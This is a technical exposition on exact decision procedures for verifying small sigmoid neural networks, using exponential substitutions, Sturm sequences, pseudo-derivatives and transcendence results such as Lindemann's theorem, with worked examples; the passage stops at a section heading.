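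The method covers a single neuron on a Euclidean ball, a skip connection, and a comparison of the output with an input. The exponent can be nonlinear, so the method also covers a neuron such as σ(x₁² + x₂² − 1), whose output depends on the distance from the origin. McCallum and Weispfenning's older procedure, as Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti describe it, also accepts formulas that contain "for all", as long as the variables it applies to do not appear in the exponent. One could ask, for example, whether some input makes the neuron's output larger than a polynomial in x and d for every d between 0 and 1.

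Control theory has a more practical use for such queries. The controller u = tanh(k·x), whose output is smoothly limited, is a single neuron. Suppose it steers a system whose state changes from x to Ax + Bu in each step, where A and B have rational entries. Let V be a quadratic function with rational coefficients that is zero at the target state 0 and positive everywhere else. The query is whether any nonzero state with V(x) ≤ c satisfies V(Ax + Bu) ≥ V(x). It involves only one step and one exponential. If no such state exists, V decreases at every step, and by Lyapunov's classical argument every path that starts in the region V(x) ≤ c approaches the target.

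### Neurons with parallel weights

Several neurons can share one exponential if their weight vectors are multiples of each other. If we add the neuron σ(4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) to the example, its pre-activation is 2z and e^(2z) is y², so the same elimination again leaves a question about z and e^z.

The same method works for any number of neurons that depend on a single direction s, once s is scaled so that every pre-activation is a whole-number multiple of s plus a bias. In an unmixed query on a polytope, two linear programs find the smallest and largest values of s, after which the original inputs are no longer needed. In a mixed query, Tarski's method eliminates the original inputs and leaves a formula in s and e^s.

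In a mixed query, the biases must still leave no constant term when the pre-activations are written in terms of z. If the second neuron were σ(4x₁ − 2x₂), its pre-activation would be 2z − 1. The formula would then contain 1/e as well as z and e^z, and the theorem of Barbagallo et al. would no longer apply.

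## One-input networks and straight lines through larger networks

A leftover constant such as 1/e does no harm in an unmixed query, because the input then enters the formula only through its exponential. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = c + v₁·σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + v_N·σ(w_N x + b_N),

and the query whether f can reach a rational threshold τ on an interval with rational ends. This becomes a question about the sign of a polynomial in one variable, which we can answer by locating the polynomial's roots. The one unusual feature is that the coefficients contain powers of e. The treatment of these powers follows Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti. The rest is an elementary derivation, not taken from a published proof.

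### From the network to a polynomial

As before, let D be a common denominator of the weights and set X = e^(x/D). Then w_i = k_i/D with k_i a whole number. If a weight is negative, the identity σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z) lets us replace the neuron with one whose weight is positive. (*Verisig* keeps the negative exponents and adds a second variable that stands for 1/X.) Each neuron then has the form

σ(w_i x + b_i) = B_i X^(k_i) / (1 + B_i X^(k_i)), with B_i = e^(b_i).

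These denominators are positive for every positive X, so multiplying f(x) ≥ τ by all of them preserves the direction of the inequality and gives a polynomial inequality in X. If all its terms cancel, f equals τ for every input. Rational biases and interval endpoints again become powers of t = e^(1/M), where M is a common denominator of all the constant exponents.

The difference of two shifted sigmoids is a small example with a bias:

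f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1).

Its output has a low peak at x = 1/2 and falls towards 0 on both sides. Here D = M = 1, so X = e^x and t = e. The two neurons are X/(1 + X) and X/(X + e), and their difference is

f(x) = (e − 1)X / ((1 + X)(X + e)).

For a positive threshold τ, the inequality f(x) ≥ τ becomes

τX² + (τ(1 + e) − (e − 1))X + τe ≤ 0.

This is a quadratic in X, and its discriminant is (e − 1)·((1 − τ)²e − (1 + τ)²). For τ between 0 and 1, the network can therefore reach τ exactly when

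e ≥ ((1 + τ)/(1 − τ))².

If τ = 1/4, the right-hand side is 25/9 ≈ 2.778, which is larger than e, so the network never reaches 1/4. If τ = 0.24, the right-hand side is 961/361 ≈ 2.662, which is smaller than e, so the network does reach 0.24. The two sides can't be equal for a rational τ, because e is irrational. They are equal when τ is the height of the peak, (√e − 1)/(√e + 1) = tanh(1/4) ≈ 0.2449.

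At τ = 0.24 the roots of the quadratic are X ≈ 1.2284 and X ≈ 2.2128. The formula x = D·ln X converts these to the inputs x ≈ 0.206 and x ≈ 0.794, so the output is at least 0.24 exactly when x is between those two values.

### Counting roots when the coefficients contain e

Larger networks produce polynomials of higher degree, for which there is usually no such formula. Sturm's theorem gives a way to count the roots of any polynomial P in an interval. It uses a sequence that starts with P and its derivative P′. Each later term is minus the remainder from dividing the term two places before it by the term just before it, and the sequence ends when a remainder is zero. We evaluate the sequence at each end of the interval and count the sign changes, ignoring zeros. If neither end is a root of P, the difference between the two counts is the number of distinct roots in the interval.

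The example with τ = 0.24 shows what this involves. After multiplying by 25, the sequence is

P = 6X² + (31 − 19t)X + 6t,
P′ = 12X + 31 − 19t,
(t − 1)(361t − 961)/24,

with t = e. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, so that X ranges from 1 to t.

| | P | P′ | Third term | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 37 − 13t, positive | 43 − 19t, negative | positive | 2 |
| X = t | t(37 − 13t), positive | 31 − 7t, positive | positive | 0 |

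P therefore has two roots in the interval. The table uses only one fact about e, that it lies between 2.7 and 2.8.

We locate the roots by halving the interval repeatedly until each piece contains at most one root. P keeps the same sign between neighbouring roots, so testing one point in each gap shows where the inequality holds. If it holds strictly at some point, it also holds nearby, so a rational input, such as x = 1/2 in the example, proves the answer is yes.

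The ends of the input interval need the same care as the roots. If we restrict x to values between 0 and 1/5, the upper end of the interval for X is e^(1/5), so M is now 5 and t = e^(1/5). Replacing e with t⁵ in P and setting X = t gives

P(t) = −19t⁶ + 6t⁵ + 6t² + 31t ≈ 0.042.

This is positive, so the output at x = 1/5 is still below 0.24 (about 0.2398). The sequence has two sign changes at each end of the shorter interval, so the interval contains no roots and the answer to the query is no.

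### Zero tests

Every step of this calculation relies on recognising zeros. A program that divides two polynomials has to test whether a leading coefficient is zero and whether a remainder is zero. Approximating the coefficients isn't enough, because no finite number of matching digits proves that two numbers are equal. Kobel, Rouillier and Sagraloff (2016), in *Computing Real Roots of Real Polynomials ... and now For Real!*, give the example (x − 1)(πx − e), on which a program never stops if it happens to split an interval at the root 1.

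For a network, we can avoid this by treating t as an indeterminate, a symbol with no particular value. Every coefficient is then a polynomial in t with rational coefficients, or a ratio of two such polynomials. Because t is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its terms cancel, so we can test for zero using only rational arithmetic.

We use numerical computation only to find the sign of an expression that we already know is nonzero. Computing t to enough digits always gives the sign. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti list known lower bounds on the distance of such a value from zero, which let us work out in advance how many digits are enough.

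Symbolic calculation also removes repeated roots. Dividing P by the greatest common divisor of P and P′ gives a polynomial with the same roots, each occurring only once. Faster numerical methods can then replace Sturm's theorem. The algorithm of Kobel and colleagues finds the real roots of any polynomial without repeated roots, provided that a program can approximate the coefficients as closely as required. It splits intervals only at points where the polynomial's value is comparatively large, so it never has to prove that a value is zero.

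Some queries have more than one condition. For a network with two outputs, we might ask for an input at which the first is at least τ and the second is at most ρ. This gives two polynomials, P and Q, whose roots together divide the range of X into gaps. Testing a point in every gap could miss a solution that exists only at a root of P, so we also need the sign of Q there. Tarski's extension of Sturm's theorem gives this sign. If the sequence starts with P and Q·P′, the difference between the two counts is the number of roots of P where Q is positive minus the number where Q is negative. In an interval with only one root of P, this difference is 1, −1 or 0, which is the sign of Q at that root.

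*Computation in Real Closed Infinitesimal and Transcendental Extensions of the Rationals* (Leonardo de Moura and Grant Passmore, 2013) describes a software library that works this way. It stores an expression in a transcendental constant as a fraction of polynomials, with the constant as an indeterminate, and finds the expression's sign by refining intervals. The library is part of Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft Research whose source code still contained it in April 2025, in the file *realclosure.h*.

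*Computing with field extensions* (de Moura, 2013) explains the library's Python interface with examples. E() returns e, and MkRoots takes a list of a polynomial's coefficients, starting with the constant term, and returns its real roots. Calling MkRoots([6*E(), 31 - 19*E(), 6]) would find the two crossing points in the example. MkRoots([-E(), 0, 0, 1]) gives the constant e^(1/3) as the real root of y³ − e.

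Users can also add their own transcendental constants, but each must be transcendental relative to those already present. De Moura and Passmore point out that √π is not transcendental relative to π, and that the sign test may run forever if a user breaks this rule. Entering e^(1/2) and e^(1/3) as two unrelated constants would break it, since the square of the first equals the cube of the second. Writing every constant as a power of a single t avoids the problem.

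### A bound with no slack

In the first example, the network's peak could never equal a rational threshold. The network

g(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x)

does produce a tie. With X = e^x, subtracting 1/2 and collecting terms gives

g(x) − 1/2 = (X − 1)³ / (2(1 + X)(1 + X²)).

Let x range from −1 to 0, so that X ranges from 1/e to 1. The numerator is negative except at X = 1, where it is zero. On this interval, g therefore reaches 1/2 at x = 0 but never exceeds it.

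These are hard to distinguish in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Near x = 0, g(x) − 1/2 is about x³/8, so at x = −0.00001 it is about −1.25·10⁻¹⁶, roughly the size of a rounding error in double precision.

A bias brings t into the calculation. If we shift the network to the right by 1/3, it becomes 2σ(x − 1/3) − σ(2x − 2/3), and the interval from −1 to 0 becomes the interval from −2/3 to 1/3. With t = e^(1/3), the numerator is, up to a positive factor,

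P = X³ − 3tX² + 3t²X − t³.

The derivative of P is P′ = 3X² − 6tX + 3t². Subtracting (X/3)·P′ from P leaves −tX² + 2t²X − t³, and adding (t/3)·P′ to that gives 0. P′ therefore divides P, and P/gcd(P, P′) is a constant multiple of X − t. The only root is X = t, which corresponds to x = 1/3, the right-hand end of the interval. P is negative below this root, so the output again reaches 1/2 but doesn't exceed it.

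The answer changes if we first round the coefficients to four decimal places. The polynomial is then

X³ − 4.1868X² + 5.8432X − 2.7183,

and its real root corresponds to x ≈ 0.307 instead of 1/3. Between 0.307 and 1/3 the rounded polynomial is positive, so the network would seem to exceed 1/2 inside the permitted interval. A triple root is especially sensitive to such errors, because it moves by roughly the cube root of the change in the polynomial's value. More decimal places would only reduce the shift.

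De Moura and Passmore describe a similar limitation in MetiTarski, a theorem prover that replaces transcendental functions with algebraic upper and lower bounds of fixed accuracy. The bounds are accurate enough for many engineering problems, where the inequalities have some slack, but too coarse for others, particularly when a proof depends on an equality.

Ties also occur in questions about monotonicity. With several inputs, such a query needs a second copy of the network, but with one input we can look at the slope instead. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so

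f′(x) = v₁w₁·h₁(1 − h₁) + … + v_N w_N·h_N(1 − h_N),

where h_i is the output of the i-th neuron. This is a polynomial in the neurons' outputs, so "Can the slope be negative?" is an unmixed query. For g, the slope has the same sign as (X − 1)²(X² + X + 1). It is never negative, so g never falls, but it is exactly zero at x = 0. For the first example, σ(x) − σ(x − 1), the slope has the same sign as e − X², which confirms that the output rises until x = 1/2 and falls afterwards.

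### Slices through networks with several inputs

The one-input method also applies to a straight line through the input space of a larger network. Let p be a point and d a direction, both with rational coordinates. On the line x = p + s·d, the only input is s, and a neuron σ(w·x + b) becomes

σ((w·d)s + (w·p + b)).

The new weight w·d and the new bias w·p + b are rational. A network with one hidden layer therefore becomes a one-input network with the same number of neurons, however many inputs it had. If linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the input region, the line meets it in an interval with rational endpoints, though the interval may be unbounded on one or both sides if the region is unbounded.

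Consider the network

F(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)

on the unit square. On the edge x₂ = 0 it is the first example, σ(x₁) − σ(x₁ − 1), so its output there stays below 0.245. At the corner (1, 1), however, the output is σ(2) − σ(−2) = tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. An exact analysis of the edge says nothing about the rest of the square.

The diagonal x₁ = x₂ = s gives a different picture. The output there is σ(2s) − σ(−s − 1), and with X = e^s the condition that it is at least 1/2 becomes

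eX³ − X² − eX − 3 ≥ 0.

The coefficients have signs +, −, −, −, which change once. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number, so there is exactly one positive root, X ≈ 1.5120, or s ≈ 0.4134. The output is at least 1/2 from this point to the corner.

The diagonal refutes the safety claim "F stays below 1/2 on the square" and shows exactly where on that line the violation begins. Slices can also show where a classifier changes its decision between two given inputs. However, a slice without a violation does not prove that the box around it is safe.

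Several slices together can prove a claim if the claim has some slack. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so when x₂ changes, F changes by at most (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 times as much. With ten horizontal slices, at x₂ = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, every point of the square is within 0.05 of the nearest slice, so F at that point is at most 0.0375 above the maximum on that slice. F increases with x₂, so the top slice has the largest maximum, about 0.7454. F therefore stays below 0.783 on the whole square.

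The argument can't settle a claim that holds with no slack, however many lines we use. The number of lines also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten positions for each input after the first, three inputs require 100 lines and five require 10,000. An exact answer for the whole region requires treating all the inputs together.

### The same idea for ReLU networks

For networks with ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0, exact slices are possible at any depth. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) divides a line segment into pieces on each of which the network is linear. In its introductory example, a network calculates a loan-approval score and a premium from a person's age and income. The person is 20, earns $30,000, and expects steady raises to $50,000 by age 30. If s runs from 0 to 1 over these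 ten years, the network's two ReLU neurons receive 3s − 1 and 4 − 6s. The first changes sign at s = 1/3 and the second at s = 2/3, so the segment has three pieces.

With sigmoids in place of ReLUs, the neurons would be σ(3s − 1) and σ(4 − 6s), and a threshold query would lead to a polynomial in e^s with powers of e in its coefficients. In the ReLU network, the breakpoints are rational, and so are the crossing points for a rational threshold, so ties can be checked by comparing fractions, without any theorem about e.

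The algorithm handles deeper networks one layer at a time, passing each piece through the next layer and splitting it wherever a neuron changes sign. With l layers of d neurons each, this produces at most on the order of d^l pieces. In practice most neurons never change sign on the segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the computation often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

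Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. On one line, where only the distance to the other aircraft varied, they found a region where the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong one and back. A plot based on sampled points had missed it. A grid of such lines also showed that an aircraft approaching from behind on the left could cause the network to advise a weak left turn towards it. They suggest checking lines for counterexamples before starting a slower verifier that covers the whole input region. The same approach can be used for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

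*Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verifying a neural network is NP-hard even with a single input and a single output, so the problem is widely believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm. If that belief is right, the difficulty for ReLU networks must come from depth, because Sotoudeh and Thakur's method takes polynomial time when the number of layers is fixed.

Restricting the inputs to a line does not help for sigmoid networks with a second hidden layer, because the first layer's outputs still appear in exponents.

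## One-input queries in which the input itself appears

In a mixed query, substituting X = e^x no longer gives a polynomial, because x also appears outside the neurons, where it becomes ln X. So we keep both x and e^x and work with exponential polynomials P(x, e^x), where P(x, y) is an ordinary polynomial in two variables.

For which inputs is σ(x) ≥ x? Multiplying by 1 + e^x gives

p(x) = (1 − x)e^x − x ≥ 0.

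The derivative of p is −(xe^x + 1). Since xe^x is at least −1/e, the derivative is always negative, so p has at most one root. There is a root r between 0.65 and 0.66, because p(0.65) ≈ 0.020 and p(0.66) ≈ −0.002. The inequality holds exactly when x ≤ r.

To decide whether σ(x) ≥ x on the interval from 0 to a rational number c, we compare c with r, the solution of σ(x) = x. If c and r were equal, e^c would be the rational number c/(1 − c), so c would be 0 by Lindemann's theorem. But σ(0) = 1/2, so 0 is not a solution. Since c and r therefore differ, the comparison always stops once r is computed precisely enough.

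### The sentences the procedure accepts

Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning (2008), in *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems*, gave a general procedure for such questions. Its input is a prenex sentence, which means that all the quantifiers stand at the front. After them comes a combination of equations and inequalities between polynomials with integer coefficients. Only the variable of the outermost quantifier may occur in the exponential function. In symbols, the sentence has the form

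Q₁x Q₂x₂ … Qₙxₙ ψ(x, e^x, x₂, …, xₙ).

Weispfenning (2000), in *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems*, had already used Lindemann's theorem to decide a class of linear problems. McCallum and Weispfenning (2012), in *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, extended the later procedure from e^x to ln x and arctan x and showed how to rewrite sentences containing hyperbolic functions such as tanh. The Redlog implementation covers only the exponential function.

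The exponential case is useful for networks because neurons with different weights can share one exponential, whereas arctan(2x) is not a polynomial in x and arctan(x). If the weights have the common denominator D, we take s = x/D as the outermost variable and replace any other x in the formula with D·s. Multiplying out the remaining denominators makes all coefficients integers.

A small control problem shows what the inner variables are for. Suppose the state x of a system changes in each step to

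(6/5)x − (tanh(x) + tanh(2x))/4 + d,

where d is a disturbance between −1/10 and 1/10. Can the state leave the interval from −1 to 1 in one step? The sentence begins "there exist x and d", and d occurs only in polynomials. Tarski's method eliminates d and leaves the question of whether

v(x) = (6/5)x − (tanh(x) + tanh(2x))/4

can be larger than 9/10 or smaller than −9/10 on the interval. The slope of v is at least 6/5 − 3/4, so v always increases. Its largest value is v(1) ≈ 0.769 and its smallest is −v(1), so the answer is no. The same answer applies to the next state, and the one after it, so a state that starts in the interval stays there forever.

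The two tanh neurons in this controller have no biases, which is natural when the target state is 0 and the controller should treat x and −x symmetrically.

Comparing two runs of a network puts two variables in exponents, which the input class forbids. One example is asking whether |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for all inputs in an interval. With one input we can again use the slope instead, because the inequality holds exactly when the slope of f stays between −L and L. The exponentiated variable must also be quantified first, which rules out the query "For every d between 0 and 1, is there an input with f(x) − x = d?" Because f is continuous, on a closed interval we can instead ask whether f(x) − x reaches a value of 0 or less and whether it reaches a value of 1 or more. Both of these questions can be written as allowed sentences.

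### Finding the roots

Eliminating the inner variables leaves a formula in x and e^x. Its truth value can change only at a root of one of its exponential polynomials, so we next isolate each root in its own small interval.

For an ordinary polynomial, we could differentiate until only a constant is left and then work backwards, since a function has at most one root between neighbouring roots of its derivative. Differentiating e^x never removes it, however. McCallum and Weispfenning's pseudo-derivative solves this. Write

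p(x) = a_m(x)e^(mx) + … + a₁(x)e^x + a₀(x).

We form the pseudo-derivative by differentiating p and dividing the result by the highest power of e^x that divides every term. This power is positive, so the pseudo-derivative has the same sign as the derivative everywhere.

When a₀ is not constant, differentiating lowers its degree by one and leaves m unchanged. When a₀ is constant, differentiating removes it, and we can then divide by at least one factor of e^x, which lowers m. The new a₀ may have a higher degree than the old one, but m never rises. Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia (2023) use this in *On the zeros of univariate E-polynomials* to show that the process always ends.

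As an example, take a neuron that receives its own output as its next input, with x = σ(6x − 3) as the condition for a steady output. We put z = 6x − 3, which gives σ(z) = (z + 3)/6, or

(3 − z)e^z − (3 + z) = 0.

The table lists this function and its successive pseudo-derivatives.

| Function | Degree pair | Real roots |
|---|---|---|
| (3 − z)e^z − (3 + z) | (1, 1) | −2.576, 0, 2.576 |
| (2 − z)e^z − 1 | (1, 0) | −1.146, 1.841 |
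| 1 − z | (0, 1) | 1 |
| −1 | (0, 0) | none |

We find the roots from the bottom up. Because 1 − z changes from positive to negative at z = 1, the function above it rises until z = 1 and then falls. That function is close to −1 when z is very negative, equals e − 1 at z = 1, and is negative when z is large, so it has one root on each side of 1.

These two roots divide the line into three pieces, and the top function only rises or only falls on each. It is positive far to the left, about −0.54 at −1.146, about 2.46 at 1.841, and negative far to the right. It therefore has exactly one root in each piece, which we can locate by repeated halving. Converting these three roots back to x gives the steady outputs 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929.

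Barbagallo and colleagues prove that every real root of P(x, e^x) is smaller in absolute value than the largest of 3H, 5 and 8n·ln(n), where n is the degree of P in x and H is the largest absolute value of its coefficients. In the example, H = 3 and n = 1, so "far to the left" means x ≤ −9, and the search can start with the interval from −9 to 9.

They also show that P(x, e^x) has at most (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 real roots, counted with multiplicity. For n = m = 1 this limit is 3, and the neuron reaches it. For N neurons with the same nonzero weight, m = N, so the output equals the input at no more than 2N + 1 points, unless the two are equal everywhere.

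### Where ties can occur

As we moved up the table, we needed the sign of each function at the roots of the function below it. Lindemann's theorem limits where the function's value at those roots can be exactly zero.

Let P(x, y) and Q(x, y) be polynomials with integer coefficients and no common factor, and suppose that P(a, e^a) = Q(a, e^a) = 0. Eliminating y from P(x, y) = 0 and Q(x, y) = 0 leaves a nonzero polynomial in x that is zero at x = a, so a is algebraic. Eliminating x instead shows that e^a is algebraic. By Lindemann's theorem, a and e^a can both be algebraic only if a = 0.

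We therefore split every polynomial into irreducible factors first. Two different factors can share a root only at 0. The same holds for a factor and its derivative, so a factor can have a repeated root only at 0. (If the derivative were a multiple of the factor, it would be a constant multiple, by comparison of degrees, and the function would have the form C·e^(kx), which has no roots.) At x = 0 we substitute y = 1 and calculate with whole numbers.

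Ties at 0 do occur. The line 1/2 + x/4 is the tangent to σ at 0, and we might ask whether σ(x) can exceed it for some x ≥ 0. The difference σ(x) − 1/2 − x/4 has the same sign as

(2 − x)e^x − (2 + x).

The function's pseudo-derivatives are (1 − x)e^x − 1, then −x, then −1. The function and its first two pseudo-derivatives are all zero at x = 0, so it has a triple root there. For positive x, −x is negative, so (1 − x)e^x − 1 falls from 0 and is negative. The original function therefore also falls from 0 and is negative. The answer is no, although σ touches the line at 0.

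Finally, we test the formula at the roots themselves, at one rational point between each pair of neighbouring roots, and at one point beyond each outermost root. At a rational point other than 0, Lindemann's theorem lets us recognise zeros as in the unmixed case. At a nonzero root of one factor, no other factor is zero. Every value whose sign we still have to compute numerically is therefore nonzero, so the computation stops.

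An earlier report, *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems* (McCallum and Weispfenning, 2006), called this approach cylindrical analytic decomposition. The name refers to cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a standard method of quantifier elimination that divides space into cells on which each given polynomial keeps the same sign.

### Counting roots with a Sturm sequence

The algorithm in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* uses a version of Sturm's theorem instead of searching through pseudo-derivatives. It treats P(x, y) as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x, and forms the sequence of remainders by dividing in y.

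The leading coefficients in this sequence are ordinary polynomials in x, and the usual argument fails where one of them is zero. The algorithm therefore cuts the line at their real roots, which are algebraic numbers. On each piece between two cuts, it adjusts the signs of the sequence so that the difference in sign changes between the two ends gives the number of roots. It tests the cuts separately.

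A simplified version for p(x) = (1 − x)e^x − x fits in a few lines. Eliminating e^x from p and p′ = −xe^x − 1 gives

(1 − x)p′ = −x·p − (x² − x + 1).

The leading coefficient 1 − x is zero at x = 1, so we split the real line there. The quadratic x² − x + 1 is always positive, so at a root of p the slope p′ has the opposite sign to 1 − x, and we adjust the sign of the second term accordingly.

| Piece | Sequence | Signs at the left end | Signs at the right end | Roots |
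|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1 | p, −(x² − x + 1) | +, − | −, − | 1 |
| x > 1 | p, x² − x + 1 | −, + | −, + | 0 |

On the first piece the number of sign changes falls from one to zero, so there is one root. On the second piece there is one sign change at each end, so there are no roots. The cut is not a root either, because p(1) = −1.

The algorithm needs signs only at the cuts, at the ends of the input interval and at infinity. Lindemann's theorem again determines when P(a, e^a) is zero for an algebraic number a. If it is zero, the first nonzero derivative gives the sign just beside the cut. This design also made it possible to bound the running time, which nobody had done for the earlier procedure.

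Pseudo-derivatives are still useful for telling roots apart. At the neuron's three roots −2.576, 0 and 2.576, the first two pseudo-derivatives have the signs (−, +), (+, +) and (−, −), which identify each root without decimal approximations. *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* calls such a list of signs a Thom encoding, by analogy with a standard way of representing algebraic numbers, and gives a rule for ordering the roots from their encodings.

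### Why biases cause trouble

As in the unmixed case, rational biases put powers of t = e^(1/M) into the coefficients. For example, the neurons σ(x) and σ(x + 1) give the coefficient e, but the input class allows only integer coefficients.

Much of the procedure still works. Tarski's method can eliminate the inner variables with t treated as one more free variable. Barbagallo and colleagues define pseudo-derivatives for arbitrary real coefficients, and their bound on the number of roots also holds for such coefficients.

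The argument about ties fails when the coefficients contain e. Suppose again that P and Q have no common factor and are both zero at (a, e^a). Elimination now shows only that a and e^a each satisfy a polynomial equation whose coefficients are polynomials in e. Lindemann's theorem does not apply, because a need not be algebraic. If a is e, for example, we would need to know whether e and e^e satisfy a polynomial equation together, and nobody has even proved that e^e is irrational.

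The following query shows that a better proof of the same kind would not remove the problem. It is an elementary construction, not taken from a published source. Let h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(x + 1), and ask whether some x satisfies

x·h₁(1 − h₂) = h₂(1 − h₁) and h₁ ≥ c,

where c is a rational number between 0 and 1. For a sigmoid neuron, h/(1 − h) equals e^z, so h₂(1 − h₁) is always e times h₁(1 − h₂). The equation therefore holds only at x = e, and the query asks whether σ(e) ≥ c. Since σ(e) ≈ 0.93810, the answer for c = 0.938 is yes. But a proof that the numerical comparison stops for every rational c would also prove that e^e is irrational.

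Schanuel's conjecture would close this gap. Chen and Xia (2024) state in *Reduction of Transcendental Decision Problems over the Reals* that, for the numbers 1 and e, the conjecture implies that e and e^e satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

*Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* shows that rewriting the formula cannot always remove the constant. The number ln 2 is a root of e^x − 2, and adding a constant to it corresponds to shifting the input. If ln 2 + 1 and ln 2 + √2 were each a root of some nonzero polynomial in x and e^x with rational coefficients, then e and e^√2 would each be algebraically related to ln 2 and hence to each other, which would contradict the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. So for at least one of the two shifts, no such polynomial has the shifted number as a root, but the proof does not show which one.

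Later methods admit more constants, but they don't give an unconditional procedure for these queries. Strzeboński's *Real root isolation for exp–log–arctan functions* (2011) covers functions that combine exp, log, arctan and real constants by arithmetic and composition, including polynomials in x, e^x and e. To isolate the roots, a program has to recognise when a constant expression is zero, and the known tests for this are guaranteed to terminate only if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell also assume the conjecture in *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials* to decide whether certain exponential polynomials with algebraic coefficients have a real root. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti allow the constant e without assuming any conjecture, but their formulas can contain only whole-number powers of e, not e^x for a real variable x.

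### Removing or replacing the biases

If the ratio b/w of bias to weight is the same for every neuron, substituting s = x + b/w removes all rational biases. Any x outside the neurons becomes s − b/w, so the substitution introduces only rational numbers into the polynomials.

Log-rational biases need no shift. Take

f(x) = σ(x + ln 2) − σ(x − ln 2).

With X = e^x, the two neurons are 2X/(1 + 2X) and X/(2 + X), and

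1/3 − f(x) = 2(X − 1)² / (3(1 + 2X)(2 + X)).

The right-hand side is zero at X = 1 and positive everywhere else, so f has the maximum 1/3, which it reaches only at x = 0. Now suppose that the input has a cost of x², and ask whether f(x) − x² can reach 1/3. This query is mixed, but all its coefficients are rational, so the procedure covers it. The condition becomes

2(X − 1)² + 3x²(1 + 2X)(2 + X) ≤ 0.

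Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at x = 0. The answer is yes, because the two sides are equal at that one input. If the question is instead whether f(x) − x² can exceed 1/3, the answer is no.

For other biases, we can replace b with ln(q), where q is a fraction close to e^b. For instance, q = 217/169 changes a bias of 1/4 to about 0.2499986. If we are free to choose the network, we can define it with the new biases, and the exact answers then apply to it. If the network is fixed, the replacement can still give a correct answer, as long as we keep track of the direction of each change.

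Suppose the query is whether f(x) can exceed a polynomial r(x) with rational coefficients on a bounded interval. Raising a neuron's bias raises its output, so raising the biases of neurons with positive output weights and lowering those of neurons with negative output weights gives a network f⁺ that is never below f. The opposite changes give a network f⁻ that is never above f. If f⁺ cannot exceed r, neither can f, and if f⁻ can exceed r, so can f. This argument is elementary and does not come from a published source.

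As an example, let f(x) = (σ(x) + σ(x + 1))/2, and ask whether the output can exceed the input for some x between 0.77 and 1. Since 87/32 is slightly larger than e, f⁺ uses the bias ln(87/32) ≈ 1.00017 in place of 1. At x = 0.77, the output of f⁺ is about 0.7690, which is below the input. Its slope is at most 1/4, while the input rises with slope 1, so the output stays below the input on the whole interval. Because f⁺ is larger than f everywhere, the answer for f is also no.

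If neither f⁺ nor f⁻ settles the query, we choose fractions closer to the original values e^b. Since the slope of σ is at most 1/4, changing a bias by ε changes the network's output by at most ε/4 times the absolute value of that neuron's output weight. We can therefore bring both networks as close to f as we like. One of them eventually settles the query unless the maximum of f − r on the interval is zero. In that case, f⁺ may exceed r somewhere on the interval while f⁻ stays below r throughout it, however close the fractions are.

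## One hidden layer with several inputs

Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂)

on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its neurons depend on two different directions, so we cannot write both with a single exponential. The procedure for mixed queries with one input therefore does not accept it, because that procedure allows only one variable in exponents. Its method would not carry over directly either. It isolates the points where a function of one variable is zero, whereas the inputs at which f equals a given threshold usually form a curve.

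Unmixed queries about such networks are still decidable because we can use the exponentials of the inputs as variables instead of the inputs.

### Verisig's theorem

Isac and colleagues cite *Verisig* for the result that verifying a sigmoid network with one hidden layer is decidable. The theorem behind this result covers networks of the form W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors. Each input x_j ranges over an interval from α_j to β_j. The condition on the outputs may be any formula of Tarski's real arithmetic, with or without quantifiers. Let d₀ be the product of the denominators in W₁. By the theorem, the query is decidable if e^b is rational for every hidden-layer bias b and if e^(α_j/d₀) and e^(β_j/d₀) are rational for every input x_j.

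The proof uses the same substitution as before, with d₀ in place of D and a minus sign in the exponent. To remove negative powers, it adds a second variable for each input and requires its product with the first to be 1. All the constants are rational by assumption, so Tarski's method can decide the resulting formula.

The network f satisfies the assumption if both inputs range from 0 to ln 2. Its weights are whole numbers, so d₀ = 1, and we can set X₁ = e^(x₁) and X₂ = e^(x₂). (The positive sign in the exponent is slightly more convenient here.) Both new variables range from 1 to 2, and the neurons are

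h₁ = X₁X₂/(1 + X₁X₂) and h₂ = X₁/(X₁ + X₂).

To ask whether f can reach τ, we multiply h₁ + h₂ ≥ τ by both denominators and divide by X₂. This gives

(2 − τ)X₁² − (τ − 1)X₁(X₂ + 1/X₂) − τ ≥ 0.

Suppose τ is between 1 and 2. The only term with X₂ in it has a minus sign, so the best choice for X₂ is the one that makes X₂ + 1/X₂ smallest. That choice is X₂ = 1, and the left side then factors into

(X₁ + 1)·((2 − τ)X₁ − τ).

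So f can reach τ exactly when X₁ can be at least τ/(2 − τ). Since X₁ is at most 2, τ is at most 4/3, and f has a maximum of exactly 4/3 at the input (ln 2, 0). A query with the threshold 4/3 is a tie, and we have settled it using only fractions.

### What the assumption excludes

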